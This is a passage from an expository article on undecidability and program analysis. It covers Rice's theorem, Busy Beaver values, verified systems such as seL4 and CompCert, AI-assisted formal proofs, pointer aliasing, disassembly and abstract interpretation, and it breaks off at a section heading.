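A LOOP program can, however, run M on x for t steps, because t is known before the loop starts. Let a program take t as its input and return 0 if M has stopped within t steps and 1 otherwise. It returns 0 on some input exactly when M stops on x. "Returns 0 on some input" is therefore undecidable for LOOP programs, as Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, proves among many similar results. Some of the comparisons are:

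| Question | Answers a procedure can always confirm, unrestricted programs | Answers a procedure can always confirm, LOOP programs |
|---|---|---|
| Does it return 0 on input 0? | Yes only | Both |
| Does it stop on every input? | Neither | Both, since the answer is always yes |
| Does it return 0 on some input? | Yes only | Yes only |
| Do two programs compute the same function? | Neither | No only |
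| Does every number appear among its outputs? | Neither | Neither |

Simpler languages can have the same difficulty. Matos points out that, for the question of whether a program ever returns 0, primitive recursive functions are no more general than polynomials with whole-number coefficients. A program that evaluates such a polynomial needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication, with no loops. Yet no procedure can always tell whether such a program ever returns 0, because that procedure would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable.

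Nontrivial properties of LOOP programs are also undecidable in Rice's own setting, where a program stands for the set of numbers it lists. Suppose LOOP programs can list the sets A and B, and only A has a given property. Then A ∪ B must differ from one of them in whether it has the property. If it differs from A, a LOOP program can list A and begin to list B as well once it finds that M has stopped on x. This program lists A ∪ B if M stops on x and A otherwise, so deciding whether the listed set has the property would decide the halting problem. If A ∪ B differs from B instead, the same argument works with A and B exchanged.

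Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, worked out exactly which properties of the computed function are decidable in languages for the primitive recursive functions. The result also covers languages for the functions computable in polynomial time, and for those that can be proved, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, to be defined on every input. Some properties, such as "returns 0 on input 0", are decidable because finitely many outputs settle them, while others are decidable only because we have the program's text.

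We can construct one of these by numbering the programs in the language and choosing a computable function h that never decreases and grows without limit, however slowly. A program has the property if, for every n, some program numbered at most h(n) gives the same first n outputs. To decide whether program i has the property, we need to check only the finitely many n for which h(n) is less than i, because otherwise program i itself meets the requirement. Each check takes finite time, since every program stops. If we ran the program without knowing its number, we could never confirm the property, because the next output might be one that no low-numbered program produces after the outputs so far.

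Hoyrup proved that every semi-decidable property in these languages is a combination of conditions of these two kinds. If a procedure can confirm a semantic property of an unrestricted program from its text, another can confirm it just by running the program. In a language where every program halts, the text adds only one useful fact, an upper limit on the number of the smallest program that computes the function.

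## One program versus all programs

The theorems so far concern a procedure that must give the right answer for every program in some language. They don't imply that any particular program is impossible to analyze, though people often read them that way, including in arguments about AI systems. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it is trivially true that for each program, some procedure is right about that program.

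### Why a single question is always decidable

The question of whether a single program P ever outputs 7 has a yes or no answer. One procedure always returns "yes", another always returns "no", and one of the two is correct. The question is therefore decidable even if nobody knows which procedure is correct, because decidability requires only that a correct procedure exists.

The same holds for any finite collection of programs, because some finite table lists the right answers. An undecidable problem must have infinitely many instances, but they can all involve the same program. For example, no procedure decides, for every input, whether Turing's universal machine halts, because the machine's inputs include the text of every other program. If we fix the input as well, only one question is left, and a procedure that always returns the right answer to it decides it.

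For a single program, then, the question is whether anyone can find the answer and prove it. Mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove Fermat's last theorem, which implies that a program searching for a counterexample never halts.

A more recent example took two months to settle. The September 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), lists a preprint in which Joseph Shunia presents a 120-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. In November, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of the hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The proof implies that Shunia's machine runs forever.

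### Searching for a proof

There is a uniform way to look for such answers. Fix a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules so precise that a program can check whether a given text is a valid proof. The usual choice is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, in which mathematicians can express nearly all ordinary mathematics. Then run this procedure on any program P:

```
search(P):
    for each text s, starting with the shortest:
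        if s is a valid proof that P never outputs 7:
            return "yes"
        if s is a valid proof that P outputs 7 on some input:
            return "no"
```

If the system proves only true statements of these two kinds, `search` never returns a wrong answer. By Rice's theorem, `search` cannot be a decider, so it must run forever on some program. The system proves neither statement about that program, although one of them is true.

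If P did output 7 on some input, a record of that run would be a proof, and `search` would eventually find it. Since `search` finds no proof, P never outputs 7, and the system cannot prove that it never does. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, derived here from Rice's theorem.

Michel's *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a program of this kind for the halting question. By the recursion theorem, there is a machine M that lists the theorems of a given system one by one and stops if it finds the statement "M never stops". If M stops, the system proves that M never stops. The system also proves that M stops, because the finite run is itself a proof, so it contradicts itself. So if the system is consistent, M never stops and the system cannot prove this.

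The argument shows that M never stops, which the system cannot prove, by assuming that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Adding its consistency as a new axiom makes "M never stops" provable, but there is then another machine that never stops, and the enlarged system cannot prove that it never stops.

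*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes an explicit 7,910-state machine whose behavior ZF cannot settle. The construction depends on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman for which he has published no proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, later machines reduced the number of states to 432 by August 2025. Four more records in eleven days of October 2026 reduced it to 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov built the 215-state machine, which has a formal verification in Rocq written with the AI model Claude.

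The 215-state machine has an instruction table of 430 entries. It goes through all possible ZF proofs and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. ZFC, the standard system that adds the axiom of choice to ZF, cannot prove it either.

To conclude that ZF also cannot prove that the machine halts, we have to assume slightly more than consistency. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "ZF is inconsistent", but the new system proves the false statement that the machine halts. Very few mathematicians worry that ZF itself proves falsehoods like this one.

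### The fifth Busy Beaver value

The Busy Beaver game gives a better idea of how hard ordinary small programs are to analyze than a machine that searches for contradictions in set theory does. Some Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, run forever when started on a tape full of zeros. S(n), the nth Busy Beaver value, is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before it stops.

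Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game in 1962 to give simple examples of functions that no program can compute. If a procedure computed S(n) for every n, we could solve the halting problem by running a machine with n states for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. For the same reason, as bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* explains, some individual values are unprovable. A ZF proof of the value of S(215) would give a ZF proof that Reshetnikov's machine runs forever.

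Each value is nevertheless a particular whole number, and people have found some of them. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the fourth "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of it in 1983. He went through printouts of the last few machines and wrote that he had "determined to the author's satisfaction that none of these machines will ever stop". In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that this number is S(5).

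*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves what that value is. The paper came from an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most contributors have no academic affiliation, and some are anonymous. One anonymous contributor, mxdys, released the full proof in Coq in 2024.

The proof has to show that every other five-state machine either stops no later or never stops. A five-state machine has ten table entries, one for each state and symbol. Each is either blank, which makes the machine halt, or one of 20 instructions, so there are 21¹⁰ tables, about 16.7 trillion. Most of them differ only in entries that the machine never uses. The proof therefore starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a blank entry. It then tries every way of filling that entry and does the same for each resulting table. It also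 removes duplicates that differ only in the names of states or in swapping left and right, which leaves 181,385,789 machines.

The collaboration then wrote a series of programs that it calls deciders. Each takes a machine and, in finite time, returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". They are not deciders in the sense used so far, because they may give up. Proving that a machine halts only requires running it for long enough. To prove that one never halts, most of the deciders look for a set of configurations with three features:

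- It contains the starting configuration.
- One step from any configuration in the set leads to another in the set.
- No configuration in the set is a halting one.

A machine with such a set can never leave it, so it never halts. One example is a machine that, whenever it reads a 0, writes a 1, moves right and stays in the same state. A suitable set contains every configuration in which the machine is in that state, the tape has either one unbroken block of 1s or no 1s at all, and the head is on the first 0 to the right of any 1s. The set may include configurations that the machine never reaches, so it is an over-approximation of the reachable ones. Checking the set is easy if a finite automaton, a machine with no memory beyond its current state, can recognise its configurations.

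| Method | How it settles a machine | Machines settled |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Runs the machine and finds that it halts, or that it repeats itself in place or shifted along the tape | 175,373,810 |
| n-gram closed position set | Builds a closed set from the short strings that can occur on each side of the head | 6,005,142 |
| Repeated word list | Describes the tape as a list of blocks, some repeated any number of times beyond a minimum | 6,577 |
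| Finite automata reduction | Checks a closed set that a given finite automaton defines | 23 |
| Weighted automata reduction | Does the same with an automaton that can also keep a count | 17 |
| Long simulation | Runs the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps and sees it halt | 183 |
| Individual proofs | Uses an argument written for that machine alone | 13 |
| Reduction to another machine | Shows that the machine soon behaves like one already settled | 24 |

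The loop decider settles nearly 97% of the machines. It checks whether the same stretch of states and symbols read occurs twice in a row. If the head is at the same position at the start of both stretches, the machine will repeat that stretch forever. The same is true if the head starts both stretches at its rightmost position so far, or both at its leftmost, because it then moves onto fresh tape in the same way each time.

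The 13 machines with individual proofs took much more work. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

For the two automata methods, the Coq proof contains 40 automata found by other programs and verifies that each defines a closed set with no halting configuration, so nobody has to trust the programs that found them. Coq also checks that the list of machines is complete, and it runs the other deciders itself after proving them correct. The main development has 27,274 lines, and another 10,553 lines cover imported material, including most of the individual proofs. It takes about 45 minutes to check on 13 processor cores, and it adds one widely accepted axiom to Coq, that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. To trust the result, a reader needs to trust Coq and read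 one commented file of 121 lines, which contains the theorem and the definitions it uses.

This gives a complete decider for five-state machines started on a blank tape. If such a machine has not halted after 47,176,870 steps, it never will. The result does not cover other starting tapes. Blanchard and colleagues list as an open question whether any five-state machine is universal. If one is, no procedure can decide for every starting tape whether that one machine halts.

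### Six states and Antihydra

With six states, there are about 33 billion machines to consider after the same reduction. The longest-running one known to halt takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of exponents in which every entry is 2 and the height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s. No computer could simulate such a machine step by step until it halts, so even confirming that it halts is hard.

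The main obstacle, however, is a six-state machine that apparently never halts. In June 2024 the collaboration picked it out from the machines that were still unsettled and named it Antihydra. *Claude Gemini And Me Go Hunt The Busy Beaver* (2025), a personal blog post, gives an equivalent program in Python, which amounts to this:

```
let a be 8 and let t be 0
repeat until t is -1:
    if a is even, add 2 to t
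    if a is odd, subtract 1 from t
    add half of a, rounded down, to a
```

The values of `a` begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303. The program stops only if, at some point, the odd values so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. The rule resembles Machiry's 3n + 1 example, the Collatz problem, and mathematicians have found problems of this type extremely hard to solve.

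A rough calculation suggests that Antihydra never halts. Suppose odd and even values turn up like fair coin tosses. Let p be the probability that t ever falls to one below its current value. The next toss either lowers t by 1 or raises it by 2, after which it must fall by 3 to get there. So p = ½ + ½p³, and the solution that applies is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. To fall from 100 to −1, t must do this 101 times, which has probability p¹⁰¹. By the time Blanchard and colleagues made their estimate, t had risen past a billion, and they put the probability of halting at about 10 to the power −224,394,395.

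That is overwhelming evidence by everyday standards, but a fixed rule rather than a coin flip determines the values of a. Blanchard and colleagues point out that bad probabilistic models can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when it provably never does. Antihydra and S(6) were both still unsolved as of early November 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*.

Other six-state machines are being settled quickly. Counting equivalent machines once, 1,214 were unsettled at the end of February 2026, according to the newsletter's February issue, and 608 on October 30. BusyBeaverWiki credits AI systems with a substantial part of the recent progress. Several of the remaining machines lead to problems like Antihydra's. Blanchard and colleagues predict, in what they call "a long standing tradition of hope", that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

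Antihydra's halting question is trivially decidable, because either a program that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "doesn't halt" is correct. If Antihydra halts, a proof exists, however long, but if it runs forever, there may be no proof in ZF. The smallest number of states at which some machine's halting can't be settled in ZF is known only to be from 6 to 215.

### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

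Antihydra is hard partly because nobody designed it. Engineers who want a proof can choose how to write their program, and rewrite it if the proof is too hard. Rice's theorem allows this because it only rules out a method that works on every program. Two long-running projects have shown how much can be proved this way about software that people use.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use the processor and memory. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500. The proof consists of 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, about 27 lines for every verified line of code. Design, documentation, implementation and verification took about 25 person-years in all, including the development of new tools.

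The main theorem is that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification of the kernel allows, which implies, among other things, that it never crashes. Further proofs cover security properties, such as keeping one program's secrets from another. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what all this takes for granted:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- The assembly code, a few hundred lines, is correct.
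- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the machine in the right initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly. One that misbehaves could overwrite the kernel, so the drivers for such devices need proofs of their own.
- For the secrecy theorem, secrets escape only through channels that the model includes. The model leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

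The kernel's use of virtual memory, the hardware feature that separates programs from one another, is safe only under certain conditions. The team proved that these conditions hold, but the project acknowledges that Isabelle cannot check whether the list is complete. On architectures where a separate tool verifies the compiled binary, users do not need to trust the compiler.

CompCert is a compiler that translates a large subset of C into assembly code for four families of processor. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq. The project's site, CompCert, gives a theorem stating roughly that, for every source program, if the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the code's behaviour improves on one of the behaviours the source program allows. For instance, the code may do something sensible where the source program's behaviour is undefined.

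CompCert's theorem guarantees that the source and compiled programs are roughly equivalent for infinitely many pairs, even though no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. This is possible because the compiler receives one program and builds the other, in 16 passes, each with its own proof. The theorem is therefore a statement about one program, the compiler, although it quantifies over all source programs. It applies only when compilation succeeds without errors, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Only use and testing show that CompCert accepts the programs people write.

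According to *The structure of CompCert*, published by AbsInt, which sells the compiler, the proof took six person-years and 100,000 lines of Coq. The theorem covers compilation from the parsed and type-checked program to assembly code. It does not cover the system's ordinary assembler and linker, which CompCert uses to process that code.

### Proofs written by AI systems

This kind of verification is rare because the proofs take person-years to write, whereas companies run automatic analysers on everyday code. AI systems are now reducing that work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to prove the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for the language of Coq (now called Rocq). The pass rewrites programs so that every intermediate result has a name. The researchers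 gave high-level guidance and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the proof. The theorem covers only source programs that terminate.

In February 2026, Stérin reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the Rocq proof of S(4), with no human help beyond the prompt. Blanchard and colleagues had cited a 58% success rate for earlier systems on the first 100 of those lemmas. The original proofs were public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, although 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. It was also given the lemmas, and breaking a theorem into the right lemmas is a large part of proving it.

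Later results are harder to attribute to memorization. According to the newsletter's July issue, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the S(5) proof from Coq to Lean, except for the arguments for Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. Translations of those two arguments followed within eleven days, so the value of S(5) has now been checked in both Coq and Lean. In November, according to BusyBeaverWiki, mxdys confirmed in Rocq the Lean proofs for 22 two-state, five-symbol machines that people had solved with AI. Nobody had solved these machines before.

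AI-written proofs can be treated like the 40 automata in the S(5) proof. Once a reliable checker accepts a proof, its source doesn't matter, so nobody needs to trust the model. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted, that its assumptions are acceptable, and that the proof doesn't exploit a bug in the checker. Coq experts reviewed the S(5) proof to rule out such an exploit. An AI-written proof of a 7,500-line kernel would still depend on the same assumptions about its hardware and boot code.

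A model paired with a checker is a much faster version of `search` with the same limit. Unless ZF is inconsistent, no model, however capable, will ever find a ZF proof that Reshetnikov's 215-state machine runs forever.

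## What a program analyser must give up

The seL4 proof took years and covers one program. Programmers also want tools that check whatever they write, within minutes and without help. Such a tool has to stop on every program. Rice's theorem then prevents it from always being right about what programs compute, so its designers must choose which failures to allow.

### Soundness and completeness

In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) defined these failures in a way that covers almost any tool. They start from an abstract domain, which is a set of assertions a tool can make about programs. Each assertion is true of some set of programs, possibly all or none, and a procedure must be able to decide whether one assertion implies another. In the domain of ranges, for example, "any output is between 1 and 5" implies "any output is between 0 and 10".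 A program that never stops satisfies both, since it has no outputs.

An analyser takes a program and returns one assertion from the domain. It is sound if the assertion is always true of the program, and complete if the assertion implies every assertion in the domain that is true of the program. Cousot and colleagues call an analyser precise if it is both. For a program that outputs 3 on some inputs and 4 on the rest, a precise analyser returns the range from 3 to 4. Returning 0 to 100 would be sound but imprecise, and returning 4 to 9 would be unsound.

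A verifier takes a program and an assertion and returns "true" or "don't know". It is sound if it returns "true" only when the assertion holds, and complete if it returns "true" whenever the assertion holds.

Some authors swap the two words. They treat a tool as producing a list of bugs, and call it sound if every bug on the list is real and complete if the list contains every bug. By contrast, a tool that is sound in the sense of Cousot and colleagues never certifies a faulty program, but may raise false alarms about correct ones.

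### Rice's theorem for analysers

A domain is trivial if each of its assertions is true of every program or of none. Cousot and colleagues proved that a sound analyser on a domain of semantic assertions is precise if and only if the domain is trivial.

Suppose that a sound analyser is precise, and consider any assertion in its domain, such as "no output exceeds 5". We can decide whether a program satisfies the assertion by running the analyser and checking whether the result implies it. If the result implies the assertion, the program satisfies it because the analyser is sound. Otherwise, the program does not satisfy it, because the analyser is precise. This procedure decides a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem the property holds of every program or of none. This is true for every assertion in the domain, so the domain is trivial.

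Conversely, on a trivial domain a sound analyser can only return an assertion that is true of every program. That assertion implies every other assertion in the domain that is true of at least one program, so the analyser is precise.

The version for verifiers needs two more conditions, because a verifier that always returns "don't know" is sound. The verifier must prove at least one assertion about each program, and if it proves an assertion, it must also prove every weaker one.

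The theorem also implies that no sound analyser on a non-trivial semantic domain is the best one, because each misses some true assertion b about some program Q. We can write a new analyser that returns b if its input matches the text of Q, and otherwise does what the old one did. The new analyser is sound and proves b, which the old one could not. In the domain of ranges, it can return the overlap of b and the old result, which makes it strictly better. Tool builders can therefore always improve their tools, though this improvement helps with only one program.

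### Checking an assertion and finding one

Any analyser can serve as a verifier if we check whether the assertion it returns implies the one we want to prove. Turning a verifier into an analyser is harder because we have to find the assertion. If the domain is finite, we can try every assertion and return the strongest one that the verifier proves. This works if the verifier meets the two conditions above and can also prove "a and b" whenever it can prove a and b separately and the domain can express the combination.

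Cousot and colleagues showed that the conversion can fail on an infinite domain. Their example contains the assertion "stops on input 0 within n steps" for every n, together with an assertion that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of these by running the program for n steps. An analyser of equal power would have to return the exact number of steps if the program stops, and the always-true assertion if it does not. It would therefore solve the halting problem. (A precise verifier is possible here because the assertions concern running time and so are not semantic.)

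They state this impossibility for every infinite domain, but their proof covers only this one, and the general statement is false. One of their own example domains contains the assertion "is at most n symbols long" for every n. Given a verifier that meets their conditions, we can try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it proves an assertion. The search always ends, because the verifier must prove something about each program, and the first assertion it proves is the strongest it can prove. Their proof still shows that analysis is harder than verification on some infinite domains, which is enough to justify the paper's title.

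### Pointers

Many questions that programmers ask of an analyser are intensional, so Rice's theorem does not settle them. Researchers have had to prove separately that these questions are undecidable, and several of the results concern routine compiler tasks.

Two pointers are aliases if they refer to the same memory. If p and q are aliases, writing through p changes what the program reads through q, so the compiler cannot assume that a value read through q before the write is still current. Most common program analyses need alias information first, according to Ramalingam's *The undecidability of aliasing* (1994). William Landi proved in 1992 that no procedure can decide whether two pointers are aliases at a given point in at least one run (may-alias). He also proved that whether they are aliases in every run that reaches that point (must-alias) is not even semi-decidable. Ramalingam gave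 simpler proofs of both results.

Analysers commonly ignore the tests in a program and assume that every branch can go either way, and Landi's results hold even for programs in which every path can occur. The easy reduction, "run M on x, then set q to p", does not show this because it relies on the tests inside M. A reduction from Post's correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946, needs no tests. An instance of the problem is a list of pairs of strings, and the question is whether we can choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that joining the first members gives the same string as joining the second members. For the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a) the answer is yes, because a + ba and ab + a are both aba.

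Given a list of pairs, write this program, in which every memory cell has two pointer fields, named a and b, that are empty to begin with:

```
build a chain of cells, linking each cell to the next
    through its a field or its b field, as the input directs
let p and q both point to the first cell
repeat one or more times, as the input directs:
    let the input choose a pair (u, v)
    move p along the fields that u spells
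    move q along the fields that v spells
```

The links of the chain spell some string. If p and q end on the same cell, they have followed the same links, so the first members and the second members of the chosen pairs spell the same string. Conversely, if some sequence of pairs solves the problem, some input makes the chain spell the common string, and p and q both end on the chain's last cell. A pointer that leaves the chain takes the value of an empty field and refers to no memory, and a run that tries to follow it further crashes. So p and q may be aliases at the end exactly when the list of pairs has a solution. Georgia Tech's notes refer to Ramalingam's proof as another reduction from Post's problem.

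### Calls, data structures and linear equations

A data-dependence analysis finds which values in a program can affect which others. A security team can use it to check whether a password can reach a message that the program sends out. In *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis*, Thomas Reps (2000) considered two refinements of this analysis. The first tracks the members of a data structure separately. If a program stores a and b as a pair c and then sets d to the first member of c, the analysis finds that d depends on a but not on b. The second tracks calls to a function separately. If a program calls a function from two places, the analysis does not treat a value passed in from one place as coming back out at the other.

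Each refinement amounts to matching brackets. Storing a value in the first member of a pair opens a bracket, and only reading the first member closes it. Calling a function from line 20 opens a different kind of bracket, and only returning to line 20 closes it. One stack is enough to match either kind alone, and efficient algorithms exist for that. But a program can store a value inside one function and read it inside another, so the two kinds can overlap without nesting, and matching both takes two independent stacks. Two stacks are as powerful as a Turing machine's tape, since one can hold the symbols to the left of the head and the other those to the right. Reps proved that the combined analysis is undecidable.

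Zhang and Su (2017) explain in *Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis via Linear Conjunctive Language Reachability* that practical tools match one kind of bracket exactly and approximate the other. Concurrent programs force a similar choice. Ramalingam (2000) proves in *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable* that no analysis can both match calls with returns and respect the points at which parallel tasks wait for each other.

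Müller-Olm and Seidl proved that no algorithm can find every linear equation between a program's variables if it must take equality tests into account. *Precise interprocedural analysis through linear algebra* (Müller-Olm and Seidl, 2004) describes an analysis that ignores these tests. It finds every linear equation, even across procedure calls, under the assumption that each branch might go either way and any non-linear assignment might produce any value.

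The results are sound, but the analysis misses some equations. For example, if a program sets y to x when x is 5, and to 5 otherwise, y always ends up as 5. Because the analysis ignores the test, it can only establish that y equals either x or 5, and no linear equation holds in both cases.

### Separating code from data

A compiled program is a sequence of bytes, some of which are instructions and some data, and the bytes don't show which are which. A disassembler translates the instruction bytes back into readable instructions. *On The Decidability Of Disassembling Binaries* (Engel, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2024) reports the usual view that no disassembler can do this correctly for every program. Bytes are code only if some run reaches them as an instruction. If a program runs a machine M on input x and then jumps to a certain address, the bytes there are code exactly when M stops on x.

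Engel and colleagues point out that a disassembler can avoid deciding which bytes are code and which are data by translating the bytes at every address as an instruction and also keeping them as data. The result behaves exactly like the original, as long as the program never modifies its own code. This is good enough for debugging but not for inserting new code, which moves existing code to other addresses and so requires knowing where every jump to a computed address can lead. Engel and colleagues proved five theorems, checked in Isabelle, about what a disassembler can achieve for five such purposes and what extra information it needs.

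Even a single instruction can be ambiguous. An instruction that puts the number 4000 into a register may be loading the address of some code or only a number. Anyone who moves the code must change the instruction if 4000 is the code's address, but leave it alone if 4000 is only a number.

A compiler determines where instructions start, which values are addresses, and how the program's memory divides into separate objects, but the finished file doesn't include this information. Engel, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable*, therefore had the build process add a record of it. They built a large collection of C and C++ programs this way, removed the other debugging information, and used the record to disassemble and then reassemble the programs. The rebuilt programs behaved like the originals on the available tests, which is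 weaker evidence than a proof. The record takes up about 17% as much space as standard debugging information.

*Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024) cites Rice's theorem as a reason why understanding compiled programs will probably never be fully automatic and why people must help. The theorem doesn't support this. It covers only semantic properties, and whether bytes are code or data is not one. A separate proof shows that separating code from data is undecidable, but it only rules out a method that works on every program, which no human expert has either. People can help with a particular program because they may have information that the tool lacks, such as what the program is for or which compiler produced it.

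### Viruses

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect others by altering them to include a copy of itself, perhaps in a changed form. Three years earlier, Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had shown that no procedure recognises every virus and nothing else. The argument was self-referential, like the one about S, the program that returned 7 whenever the decider classified it as never doing so. If D were such a procedure, it would give the wrong answer for a program that runs D on its own text and infects other programs exactly when D returns "not a virus".

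Recognising one known virus is easy. Cohen's example virus marked infected files with the first line 1234567, so a system could refuse to run any file that starts with that line. The virus's author could then change the line to 123456. Cohen expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other in this way. He suggested that defenders might accept flagging many harmless programs and missing some viruses to catch a large number of others.

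False alarms also do harm. Cohen observed in the 1987 paper that when cautious rules about which programs may share information are applied without exact knowledge, a system becomes less and less usable until every user is isolated. Less caution was also risky. In each of five trial attacks on a Unix system, run with the administrators' permission, his virus gained full control in under an hour.

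Even a perfect virus detector would not separate harmful programs from harmless ones, because a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by Cohen's definition. In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, Bergstra and Ponse (2004) instead defined a way of assessing the risk that a program poses, which is decidable for a large class of program behaviours.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

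Georgia Tech's notes describe the most common compromise, which is to over-approximate the states a program can reach. A program's state is its current position in the code together with the values of its variables. Some states are bad, such as being about to divide by x when x is 0, and the analyser checks whether the program can reach one. It usually cannot compute the exact set of reachable states, so it computes a set that includes all of them and possibly others. If this larger set contains no bad states, the program is safe. Otherwise the analyser raises an alarm, but the user cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the program can really reach a bad state. By Rice's theorem, a sound analyser that always stops must raise some false alarms if the property is semantic and non-trivial.

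A tool can err in the other direction by reporting only errors it has found in an actual run or an exact simulation of one. Bounded model checking, for instance, explores every run up to a certain length. Each error it reports is real, but a program with no reported errors may still fail in a longer run.

Another option is to give no answer in hard cases. A tool can return "unknown", as the programs that classified five-state Turing machines did, or it can keep running, like `search`. A search with a time limit can return "unknown" when the time runs out.

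A person can also supply the missing part of a proof. For a loop, this is usually an invariant, an assertion that holds at the start of every pass. Finding a suitable invariant is usually the hard part. The tool then checks that the invariant holds before the first pass and that each pass preserves it. If the body of the loop contains no further loops, and the code and the invariant use only addition and comparison of whole numbers, this check is decidable. The closed sets in the proof of S(5) are also invariants.

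### Changing the program

The remaining ways out place conditions on the program. A type system sorts values into kinds, such as numbers and text, and the compiler rejects any program that its rules cannot show to use them consistently. Take the expression

```
1 + (if n × n ≥ 0 then 1 else "one")
```

The expression always evaluates to 2 when n is a whole number, but a typical type checker rejects it because the two branches have different types and the checker doesn't work out which one will run. The programmer has to rewrite the expression, which is normally easy. Such a type checker is a sound verifier that raises false alarms, and programmers tolerate these because they can see how to satisfy the checker.

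Cousot and colleagues compare type checking to verification, and they compare type inference, in which the compiler works out the types itself, to analysis. In System F, a small language with very expressive types, a procedure can check any program in which the programmer has written out all the types. Joe Wells proved in 1994 that no procedure can decide whether suitable types exist for a program written without them.

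The Rust language applies the same approach to aliasing. While one reference can change a piece of data, no other reference to that data may be in use. The compiler rejects any program it cannot show to follow this rule, including some that do follow it, so it doesn't have to solve Landi's problem. Programmers who need more freedom can mark a block of code as unsafe and take responsibility for it.

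Some restrictions can be checked without analysing the code. Whether any run of a compiled program modifies the program's own instructions is undecidable, but Engel and colleagues note that none will if no part of memory is both writable and executable. A tool can check this by comparing the list of writable addresses with the list of executable ones.

Finally, the computer can check a property while the program runs. In many languages, every array access includes a test that the position exists, and the program stops with an error if it doesn't. The test takes a little time, but stopping is safer than letting the program use memory outside the array.

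Run-time checks can also enforce semantic properties. From any program P we can build a program P′ that runs P but loops forever whenever P is about to output 7. P′ never outputs 7, and if P never does either, they compute the same function. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because we can build P′ without knowing whether P ever outputs 7, and no procedure can decide in general whether P and P′ compute the same function.

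Run-time checks work only for properties that a program violates at a definite moment, because the check must intervene just before the violation. A program that runs forever never reaches such a moment. A time limit would make every program stop, but it would also cut off slow programs that were about to finish.

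## Abstract interpretation, worked through

An analyser that over-approximates the states a program can reach must find its larger set in finite time, even if the program runs forever. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general method for this, abstract interpretation. The analyser steps through the program much as a computer would, but it works with elements of an abstract domain, such as ranges of numbers, where the computer would have exact values. A small loop is enough to show how it works:

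```
x = 0
while x < 100:
    x = x + 1
```

### The exact set of values

Let H be the set of values that x can have when the program reaches the test `x < 100`. A value in H is either 0, from the first line, or v + 1 for some v in H that passed the test. So

H = {0} ∪ {v + 1 : v is in H and v < 100}.

A set that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, meaning that the right-hand side turns it into itself. An equation can have several fixed points. The set of all integers up to 100, including the negative ones, is a fixed point here, because 0 belongs to it and every member is one more than another member below 100. But the program never reaches the negative numbers. The exact answer is the smallest fixed point, the integers from 0 to 100.

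We can find this set by starting with the empty set and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. This gives {0}, then {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, and after 101 rounds the set stops growing. Without the test in the program, the set would grow forever. No procedure can compute the exact set for every program, since it could then decide, for instance, whether a variable is ever zero at line 12, which is undecidable.

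### Abstraction and concretisation

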